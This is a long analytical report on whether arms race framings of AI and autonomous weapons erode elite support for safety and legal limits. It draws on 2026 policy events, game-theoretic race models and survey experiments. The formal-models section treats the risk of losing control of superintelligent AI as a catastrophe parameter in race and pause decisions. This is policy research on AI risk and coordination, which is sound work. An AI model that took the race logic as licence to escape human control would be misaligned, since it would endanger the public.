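# Do arms race framings weaken elite support for safety constraints?

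## The question and the terms it uses

An arms race framing describes a weapon or a technology as a contest with a rival that one side will win and the other will lose. Critics suspect that this framing makes leaders less willing to accept safety or legal limits. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026. The next day, President Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson responded that the United States must not lose its edge over China, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

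Trump and Johnson also said that AI needs some guardrails. Such support involves no trade-off until a guardrail slows something down, so this report defines a safety constraint as a rule, test, delay or device that lowers the risk of accident, misuse or loss of control but also reduces speed or performance. A legal constraint is a limit that comes from a treaty, the laws of war or domestic law.

### From a rival's progress to a decision

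The critics' claim has several steps. Someone tells a decision maker that a rival is catching up or has pulled ahead, or describes the competition as a race. The decision maker feels more threatened, and the threat makes a safety rule seem too burdensome. The decision maker then drops the rule, weakens it or refuses to adopt it. Outsiders usually see only the first and last steps, such as a speech about a rival and the repeal of a rule some months later. The steps in between may not have happened, and the rule may have been repealed for some other reason.

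An arms race message may not change people's sense of threat. Some already believe that the rival is close, so the message can't raise their concern much. Others doubt it, and they have reason to, because relative strength in AI is hard to measure. R. David Edelman, chief cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, told Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, that estimates of the American lead range from three to 18 months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI systems can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that measurements of their capabilities are imprecise and often off target. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about the balance of power.

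An official who fears a rival may still keep the rule. The official can respond by raising the budget and leaving the tests alone, and some officials will see the tests as part of winning, since a weapon that fails in the field is no use. Fear of the technology can also outweigh fear of the rival. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reported that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from the head of the AI company Anthropic had convinced him to favour slowing down.

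A senator's change of mind about an AI law may also have no effect on policy, because the senator still needs a majority and, as Basu notes, any serious regulation would have to survive Trump's veto. Congress has let even narrow AI bills fail for years, so another failed bill in 2026 is poor evidence that talk of a race was the cause.

### What a rival has done and what people make of it

Rival information is a claim, true or false, about how far an adversary has got. A framing is an interpretation of that claim given to the listener. For example, "Their best model is six months behind ours" is rival information. One adviser could frame six months as enough time to test properly, and another could frame it as too short a lead to pause for even a day.

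People often treat a race framing and information about a rival's progress as one thing, because they appear together in speeches. In September, Trump said that the United States leads China, and he reached the same conclusion that others draw from falling behind, which is to keep going because "whoever wins AI wins". A race framing, then, does not need bad news about the rival. So a study that gives its respondents an alarming fact and a race slogan in the same paragraph cannot show which of them caused any effect.

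### Building, limiting oneself and limiting everyone

"Support for safety" covers attitudes that can move in opposite directions. Suppose the owner of a taxi firm hears that a rival in the same town is getting customers home faster.

- **Building a capability:** she buys faster cars.
- **A one-sided limit,** which binds only one's own side: she tells her own drivers to stay under 50 kilometres an hour, whatever the other firm does.
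- **A mutual limit,** which binds the rival as well: she asks the town for a speed limit that the police enforce on everybody.

The news might well lead her to buy the cars, scrap her own rule and campaign harder for the town's rule. She would look reckless in a survey that asked only about the cars, and like a safety advocate in one that asked only about the town's rule.

In AI, the same limit can be mutual at one level and one-sided at another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed his own company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which is a one-sided limit. He also proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such a deal would bind Anthropic's American competitors but not Chinese companies, so it would be mutual between companies and one-sided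 between countries. His plan then extends to coordination with authoritarian governments, where possible. When the companies asked for limits on everyone, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, replied that they could slow themselves down, which would be a one-sided limit.

### Why one-sided limits are hard to keep

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes the idea from a 1978 article by Robert Jervis and gives poison gas as an example. German fears about French work on gas helped spur Germany to develop its own chemical weapons in the First World War. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

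Describing AI development as a race may worsen the security dilemma. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that when policymakers treat AI as a race, each country's extra investment looks like hostile intent to the other, so the belief in a race creates one. They predict this effect but do not measure it. A leader who arms in a security dilemma is not necessarily making a mistake. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who holds that arming is sometimes the rational choice even when the rival will arm in reply, while in other situations restraint or arms control serves a state better.

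Reciprocity means keeping a rule because the other side keeps it, and for as long as it does. It is easy to confuse with race reasoning because both make one's own restraint depend on the rival. In reciprocity, restraint depends on whether the rival keeps the rule, and in race reasoning it depends on the rival's capabilities. A general who abandons a rule because the enemy broke it is acting on reciprocity, while one who abandons it because the enemy's weapons have improved is acting on race reasoning, even if the enemy has kept the rule. Reciprocity can also sustain restraint, which is the hope behind the "mutual slowing" between the United States and China that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, called for in September 2026.

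### Learning about elites from surveys

Much of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different information. Half of a sample might read that a rival has nearly finished a new weapon, while the other half reads nothing about a rival. If the first half then shows less support for a testing rule, researchers can attribute the difference to the text, because chance alone decided who read it.

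*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pools 138 experiments on framing in politics and finds that the effects exist but are limited. Scholars have mostly used such experiments to study how easily leaders sway citizens. This report asks how the arms race framing affects leaders themselves, though many of them also spread it.

Elites here are the people whose choices set policy: leaders, legislators, officials, senior officers, expert advisers and the heads of leading AI companies. Researchers define the term differently. Costa's *How Responsive are Political Elites?* counts every government official from members of Congress to municipal bureaucrats. That definition suits research on how officials answer citizens' letters, but for a question about weapons or AI it includes many people who will never decide anything relevant and omits company heads, who decide a great deal.

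Elites are hard to recruit, so most experiments use ordinary citizens. Whether the results carry over depends on the elite-public gap, which is the difference in how decision makers and ordinary citizens answer or react to the same question. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies that had run the same experiment on both groups. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) rechecked his work in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. Kertzer had compared 162 effects and found that elites and the public reacted differently in only 19 of them, about 12%, after correcting for the number of comparisons. On its face, this suggests that results from ordinary citizens usually carry over to elites.

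Guntermann and Lenz confirmed the figure but showed why it is less reassuring than it seems. After they dropped placebo tests and other comparisons that did not belong, only 28 treatments had a clear effect on the public and only 30 had one on elites. Elites and the public will look alike when a treatment affects neither group. Among the 30 treatments that clearly affected elites, the two groups reacted differently to 19, or 63%. That percentage probably overstates the gap, because selecting treatments with large effects on elites also selects those whose estimates were high by chance. The sample of 30 is also small. Still, the result is enough reason not to assume that the two groups respond alike.

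Small samples make null results hard to interpret. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average study in political science has an 11% chance of detecting an effect that exists. If a study of 60 legislators finds that race framing has no effect, the framing may not influence legislators, or the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

Elites and citizens seem to start from similar places. Among respondents who had received no treatment, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Bram, of the University of Texas, Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. But he studied domestic politics, where legislators have no special knowledge of a foreign adversary. On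 weapons and AI, senior officials may have secret intelligence and may be blamed for an accident as well as for falling behind. They also hear the race argument for years from people with budgets at stake, whereas a survey respondent reads one paragraph.

### Erosion, and what else could explain it

Erosion means that support for a particular limit falls, or that the limit itself weakens, compared with what would have happened without the race framing or the rival information. Repeals, waivers and shorter test periods all count, but higher spending on the capability does not, as long as the tests stay. An official who says "we will test if they do" is harder to classify, because they have given up a one-sided limit and backed a mutual one. If no agreement follows, the practical result is no limit.

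If support for safety constraints does fall, the simplest explanation other than the framing is that the threat is real and the response reasonable. By Glaser's reasoning, a careful leader might accept more risk of accident if the rival is close and would use a lead badly, whatever words the advisers chose. The constraint would still have weakened, but because of the rival rather than the framing.

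People who already disliked the limit may also use the race argument because it sounds better than their earlier reasons. Edelman suspects something like this in Washington, where he sees the race as "a rationalization of policy, sort of a post facto". Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), calls the arms race narrative a political tool against regulation, and Arbel and Tokson think it can give companies that neglect safety a "convenient alibi". Basu reports the opposite suspicion among Trump's allies, who regard the companies' alarm as a ploy to lock in favourable rules.

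Programmes sometimes cut testing even without a rival. The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development. Scharre recounts that under schedule pressure the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The manager blamed a funding deadline.

These explanations can be true together, and they lead one to expect different things:

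| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Race framing weakens support | Support falls when the framing changes and the facts about the rival do not, even among people who had favoured the limit |
| The threat is real | Support follows the rival's actual progress and recovers when better information shows the rival further behind |
| Opponents borrow the argument | The same people opposed the limit before the rival advanced and still oppose it when the rival falls back |
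| Deadlines and budgets | Programmes with no rival cut tests about as often |

### Whether AI competition is an arms race at all

Many scholars object to calling AI competition an arms race. Scharre applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal and simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. Military budgets normally grew by 4 or 5% a year, and in an arms race by more than 10%. Scharre put American military spending on AI research at about $5 billion in fiscal 2020, some 0.7% of the defence budget, which was far too little to meet that definition. Spending on AI has since risen sharply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Hass of estimates that American data centres and computing will cost a trillion dollars or more next year. But that money comes mainly from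 technology companies, and Wallace's definition concerns military budgets.

The other objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, rather than a weapon. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge groups it with electricity and telecommunications. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to agree, for this reason, that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military AI. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. Arbel and Tokson would drop the word "race" as well, because AI has no finish line and ideas leak. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own four months later.

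Experts also disagree about whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Edelman says the idea of a race is more deeply built into policy in China than in the United States. These disagreements don't settle whether the arms race label affects people who believe it. Scharre, who rejects the label, still warns that armed forces that think they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems.

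## What formal models predict when a rival is close behind

Game theorists have used formal models to study Scharre's worry about cut corners. They write equations for what each competitor wants and knows, then work out what each would do if it made no mistakes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) sets out a model of an AI race that many later writers have extended.

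### Safety as the price of speed

In one formal model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a team that wins at a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

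A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity, where enmity is how much more the team values its own success than the rival's. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know exactly how far apart they are. The leader would like full safety, but if it is too careful the laggard will overtake it. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. The laggard has two options:

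- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI works with probability s, so the laggard can expect s × (1 − enmity).
- **Overtake.** The laggard must drop its own safety level to just below s − gap. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − gap, so that is what it can expect.

The rival does better by overtaking if s − gap > s × (1 − enmity), where s is the leader's safety level. This simplifies to s > gap ÷ enmity, so s can't go above gap ÷ enmity, or above 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

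| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the last row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard would get 0.3 by letting it win and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. At a safety level of 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking.

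In these terms, information about the rival changes the gap, while framing changes enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and an intelligence report convinces everyone that the gap is 0.2 rather than 0.5. The leader's safety level falls from 1 to 0.4, even if nobody mentions a race. Now suppose the gap is 0.2 throughout and enmity starts at 0.25. A speech persuades both sides that the loser will lose everything, which doubles enmity to 0.5. The safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.4, although nobody has learned anything new about the rival.

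Enmity and the size of the gap also interact. If the gap is 0.5, the same speech has no effect, because the lead is large enough for full safety at either level of enmity. Likewise, at enmity 0.25, news that the gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.3 has no effect, because the smaller lead still leaves room for full safety. An experiment on people who believe their side is far ahead could therefore find that race framing does nothing, and the result wouldn't carry over to people who believe the rival is close.

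The enmity in the formula is the laggard's, because the laggard's temptation to overtake limits how cautious the leader can be. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so this distinction doesn't arise in their model. A race speech in the leading country would weaken that country's precautions only indirectly, by convincing its leaders that the rival is desperate or by making the rival desperate. In the lagging country, the speech raises the temptation directly.

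Enmity can also be high either because the competitors are old enemies or because the technology matters so much that losing would be dangerous whoever won, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They doubt that the United States would have run the same risks with the atomic bomb if Britain had been the other contender. They also doubt that a state building its next fighter jet would cut many corners even against a bitter rival, because coming second would do it little harm. An arms race framing can influence what people believe about the rival or about the stakes.

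### Whether it is safer to know

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how much teams are better off knowing. They drew each team's capability at random and compared three situations. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
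- 42% if everyone knows everything

They call this "the curse of too much information". A team that doesn't know where it stands is reluctant to gamble, because it has as much reason to protect a lead as to close a gap, but two teams that discover they are level have every reason to gamble. The ranking depends on the model's parameters, though. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when each knows only its own position, and 67% when they have full knowledge.

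Emery-Xu and colleagues found that whether revealing capabilities makes a race safer depends on how much luck affects who wins. In the original model, the state with the higher score always wins. They instead gave the lower-scoring state some chance, and used a number called decisiveness to set how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a good deal, so openness is then safer than secrecy. The second is stronger when small leads decide the race. In their worked example, with enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

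This result compares open capabilities with secret ones, averaged over every possible gap between rivals. A politician who warns that a rival is close behind tells people only that the gap is small. In these models, that warning should lower safety or leave it unchanged, even where openness is safer on average. The politician may also claim that a lead would be decisive, for example that a few months' advantage will settle everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may raise the risk by making a lead seem decisive.

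They illustrate the model with historical cases. The United States and the Soviet Union were visibly close in the space race. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite project, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons know they are far behind and have stayed within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their example of a wide gap combined with secrecy is the American missile build-up that followed the mistaken estimate of a "missile gap".

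Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't test it. They are also mostly about building rather than safety limits.

### Desperate laggards and safer weapons

In Armstrong's model, a tie is the most dangerous position. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion with a model that has multiple rounds. In each round, a state can use the new technology immediately or wait until it understands it better. A state that waits may learn to get the same performance at less risk, but its rival may win in the meantime.

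A laggard waits if it would not much mind losing. It also waits if it is so far behind that its technology would probably fail, because a gamble would gain it nothing. A laggard that is both hostile and fairly capable gambles on its inferior technology. If that laggard then catches up, it can compete without being reckless, and the shared risk falls.

So a leader who hears that a rival has caught up shouldn't assume the danger has grown. Between bitter rivals, the danger may have peaked earlier, when the rival was behind but had just enough capability to gamble. Between moderate rivals, the risk rises as the laggard catches up, as intuition suggests.

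Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the most powerful version of a weapon has a 25% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, while a weaker version has a 5% chance. Two moderately hostile states might both settle for the weaker version. Engineers then reduce the risk of the powerful version to 15%. Both states now think it is worth using, so the risk of disaster with each use rises from 5% to 15%.

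Risk compensation means that people take more risks once an action becomes safer. But once a technology is safe enough that both states would use its strongest version anyway, each further safety improvement reduces the risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they were already prepared to use the strongest version. Risk compensation matters most when states are still holding back, as Stafford and colleagues believe the major military powers have been with fully autonomous weapons. It can also lead officials to abandon a rule because the technology now seems safe enough, regardless of a rival's progress.

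### When stopping is in a state's own interest

The usual case for racing rests on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how this argument applies to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, and rejects it. The paper argues that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

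In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. A leader in a prisoner's dilemma races whatever the rival intends, but in a trust dilemma the choice depends on what the leader believes the rival will do. A claim such as "they will never stop" can therefore lead a state that was willing to hold back to race instead.

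*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each situation arises. Two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of experts. The model measures the severity of that disaster against the value of a safe win, so a severity of 2 means that the disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a disaster is never worse than defeat by the most hated rival.

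In a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a side that leads by 0.2 an 88% chance of winning if neither side cuts corners.

| Leader's advantage | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cost below 1.6 | Never | Cost from 1.6 to 8.9 | Cost above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | Cost below 1.4 | Cost from 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Cost above 3.6 |

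Trust matters most when the two states are level. Over a wide range of costs, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. A clear lead removes that uncertainty, but a responsible leader may then pause while the trailing state tries to get ahead.

Race framing also affects how bad leaders must think a disaster would be before a mutual pause becomes possible. For two evenly matched states, the first such threshold drops from 1.6 to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. Leaders who believe the winner takes everything must therefore think a disaster about twice as bad for a pause to be possible.

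At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that can watch and respond to each other, shows why both positions make sense. If two firms can see each other stop, and each is sure that the other is rational, they stop in time. If each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, both keep going until disaster strikes. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

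In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At moderate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. At high risk, unrestrained racing is no longer stable.

If the rate of disaster is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety research, joint restraint becomes possible once that rate reaches (1 − g) × (a − b). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, a is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and b is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. With g at 0.9, a at 2 and b at 1, the threshold is 0.1. If each firm loses more from the other's progress, with b at 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.05.

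In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a fiercer rivalry makes joint restraint possible at a lower level of risk, because most of what each firm gains by racing cancels out when both race. Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply the opposite, because the two models treat cheating differently. In Roussel and colleagues' game, each state chooses once, so a state that pauses can lose the race before it has a chance to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up in return. Whether a race framing makes a mutual limit harder or easier to accept may therefore depend on whether each side can catch the other cheating in time to respond.

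Their treatment of secrecy supports this. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. At middling risk, joint restraint then survives only if rivals detect cheating soon enough. Outside evaluators working within the companies, like those to whom Amodei offered access, would speed up detection. So letting rivals see each other's capabilities, which tempts close rivals to cut corners in Armstrong's model, makes joint restraint possible in this one.

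The gap between rivals still matters even when they are willing to make a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, the pact can prevent a race only within a middle range of gaps. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

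The formal models mostly support mutual limits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also examines what one company can achieve alone. Gan models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. If they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, it takes 69 months, and the chance is about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

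Gan attributes most of the excess speed to the contest for the market rather than to companies ignoring the harm they might do others. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordination at a 75% risk, and 44% at a 25% risk. But Gan assumed how fast the companies race and then set the strength of the contest to match, so these figures describe a scenario and are not evidence about real companies. The more robust point is that audits alone don't make a company less eager to be first. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 and which sets no limit on speed.

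### Whether leaders reason like the players

A model shows what follows if people want certain things and reason well, but it can't show whether ministers or chief executives want those things or reason that way. Nobody has measured a government's enmity, and Edelman's estimates of the American lead vary too widely for a leader to know which row of a table applies.

Some of the conclusions also follow directly from the models' assumptions. In Armstrong's model, cutting safety always increases speed, but officials who see tests as part of winning don't face that trade-off. The models also treat a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the need to win elections may push a governing party towards decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

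They also accept that leaders act on perceptions, and they argue that leaders increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but their formulas depend on how bad a disaster would be relative to losing to the rival. Someone can sign a letter about extinction and still think that losing to China would be worse.

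*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, as Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for a desperate laggard. But the models disagree about close races. In Armstrong's model a close race is the least safe case, while in Stafford's a close race between bitter rivals can be safer than one with a clear laggard, so either outcome in the real world would fit one of them. To tell the models apart, a researcher would have to ask decision makers separately how close they think the rival is, how bad losing would be, and whether the rival would stop if they did.

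## Experiments on weapons and the laws of war

Political scientists have asked ordinary citizens questions of this kind in survey experiments. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack, suit these experiments because few people have a settled view of them and governments have been discussing possible limits on them at the United Nations since 2013.

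### How firm the opposition to autonomous weapons is

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55% opposed them and 53% backed the campaign for a ban. Opposition was strongest among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military.

In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) describes an experiment testing how firm that opposition was. Some people answered a question without any context, while others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they worked better than the alternatives, or that they worked no better. Support rose when the context made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz later told an audience at Colgate University that moral qualms went away once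 people heard that American adversaries were already developing and using such weapons, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

Horowitz used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) rather than a cross-section of the country. Respondents who were given no context still opposed the weapons much as Carpenter's had.

Carpenter objected that every scenario Horowitz added to the bare question favoured the weapons (*How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). She also said he had made people focus on short-term military need rather than civilian deaths and the gradual dehumanising of war. Horowitz replied that people already opposed the weapons, so a scenario in which they did worse would probably just have raised the opposition. He wanted to see whether favourable information could lower it.

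The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite polls as evidence of that conscience. Horowitz thought public opinion shifted too easily with context to support that argument yet.

Carpenter's objection also limits what the experiment can show about arms races. If people read only reasons to build, their answers show how far opinion can move when nobody argues the other side. But officials who hear that a rival is ahead will often also hear from someone who wants to keep the limit.

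### News that other countries are building them

In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,500 Americans. Telling randomly chosen respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for the weapons. But competition from other countries made no difference to support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

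DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that security concerns can override people's opposition to taboo weapons. That explains the effect of a rival's programme better than the effect of an ally's, because an ally's weapon is not much of a threat. People may have taken the news as a sign that the weapons were becoming normal, or that a ban had little chance. In that case, some of what looks like fear of falling behind is a belief that everyone is building such weapons, and a speech could create that belief without mentioning an enemy.

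In this experiment, a fiercer rivalry raised support for the weapons but had no detectable effect on support for cooperation. The formal models had disagreed about whether rivalry makes a mutual limit harder or easier to accept. The sample was large enough to detect the change in support for the weapons, so a large effect on support for cooperation is unlikely, though there could be a small one. But respondents can favour "global cooperation" without giving anything up, even if they would prefer to build first and negotiate later. Their answers don't show whether they would accept inspections or a delay.

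In the same survey, people who saw more competition from other countries also supported the weapons more. So did people who favoured militarism, American dominance or AI in general. Causation could run in either direction, since people who already want a weapon have a reason to notice who else is building one.

Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a Gallup survey that asked whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and then whether it should do so if other countries developed them first. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 3,128 adults took part between 25 April and 5 May 2025, and strong support rose by 13 points.

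| Answer | First question | If other countries develop them first |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 39% | 53% |
| of which strongly support | 12% | 25% |
| Oppose | 48% | 32% |
| Neither | 13% | 15% |

Axios named China in its headline, but Vigers and Lall describe a question about other nations in general.

Asking people the same question twice, with one condition added the second time, gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning them to one version. Someone who has just opposed a weapon can tell from the second question that the added condition is supposed to matter. Some people will go along with the hint, and others will repeat their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves. In an experiment, half the sample would see only the second version and would have no first answer to compare it with.

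The second question also asks people to predict how they would react to a hypothetical condition. Their answers can show that they understand why the condition matters, but not how many would change their minds if it arose. So the 14-point rise in the Gallup survey is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, though its direction matches the experiment by DiGiuseppe and colleagues.

Even the answers to Gallup's first question may not be a baseline unaffected by thoughts of rivals. In the same survey, 87% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, and they may have had a rival's weapons in mind before Gallup mentioned them.

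### Who the enemy is and how often the weapon makes mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what they told respondents about the risk of hitting the wrong target. The opponent's identity had no significant effect on support for using the weapons. The information about risk affected support similarly in all four countries. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

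This result is compatible with the finding on rivals because the two experiments varied different things. DiGiuseppe and colleagues varied how far other countries had got, which is close to what the race models call the gap, while Rosendorf and colleagues varied who the opponent was, which is closer to enmity. Their null result is only weak evidence against an effect of enmity, because most people would hate to lose to either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Comparing a bitter enemy with a mild competitor might give a different result.

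*Algorithmic Aversion?* examines the risk of mistakes in more detail. 999 Americans each read one of five versions of a story about an operation against insurgents under a UN mandate. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one, and respondents said which they preferred. They were averse to the autonomous drone at first, but opinion moved quickly in its favour when the story gave it even a slightly lower risk of misidentifying targets. Stating explicitly that military commanders would be responsible for civilian deaths did not reduce opposition, and concern for human dignity had only a limited effect.

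Much of the opposition therefore seems to depend on the risk of accidents, and testing shows how often a weapon makes mistakes. A government could weaken public support for a ban by publishing good test results, without mentioning a rival. That would be an example of the risk compensation that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled. But public concern about mistakes also gives officials a reason to keep testing during a race. Neither experiment set concern about mistakes against concern about a rival by telling participants that the rival was ahead and that catching up would mean fewer tests.

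*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images of supply routes to finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last was the least popular in every country.

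Across the six uses combined, people who saw AI as beneficial to society were the most supportive, followed by people with hawkish views about military force. Moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive.

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of military AI, but they were more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents see the risks as a reason why their country needs the technology. A simpler possibility is that people who think AI is powerful expect both more benefit and more harm from it. The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't randomly vary respondents' fear of AI or distrust of Russia. But the result is evidence against the idea that worry about AI automatically leads to support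 for restraint.

### When the other side breaks the law

No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons, so experiments about them can't show how people treat a rule that already binds their country. Experiments about the treatment of prisoners of war can, because international humanitarian law (the rules for conduct in war) forbids states to abuse prisoners, even in retaliation for an enemy's abuses.

*International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace, 2013) tested whether knowing the law changes people's views. Chicago Policy Review's *Who Cares if We Violate the Geneva Convention?* summarises its two surveys. In 2008, 2,737 Americans read about a prisoner of war and said whether they approved of torture to get information. Approval was 44% among people who read nothing about the law and 38% among those told that international law forbids torture. Liberals' approval fell by 10 points,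 while conservatives' approval did not measurably change.

Some respondents also read that the prisoner's government was abusing American prisoners. Knowing the law reduced approval of torture more among these respondents than among others. Wallace concluded that the law has its strongest effect where the pressure to torture is greatest.

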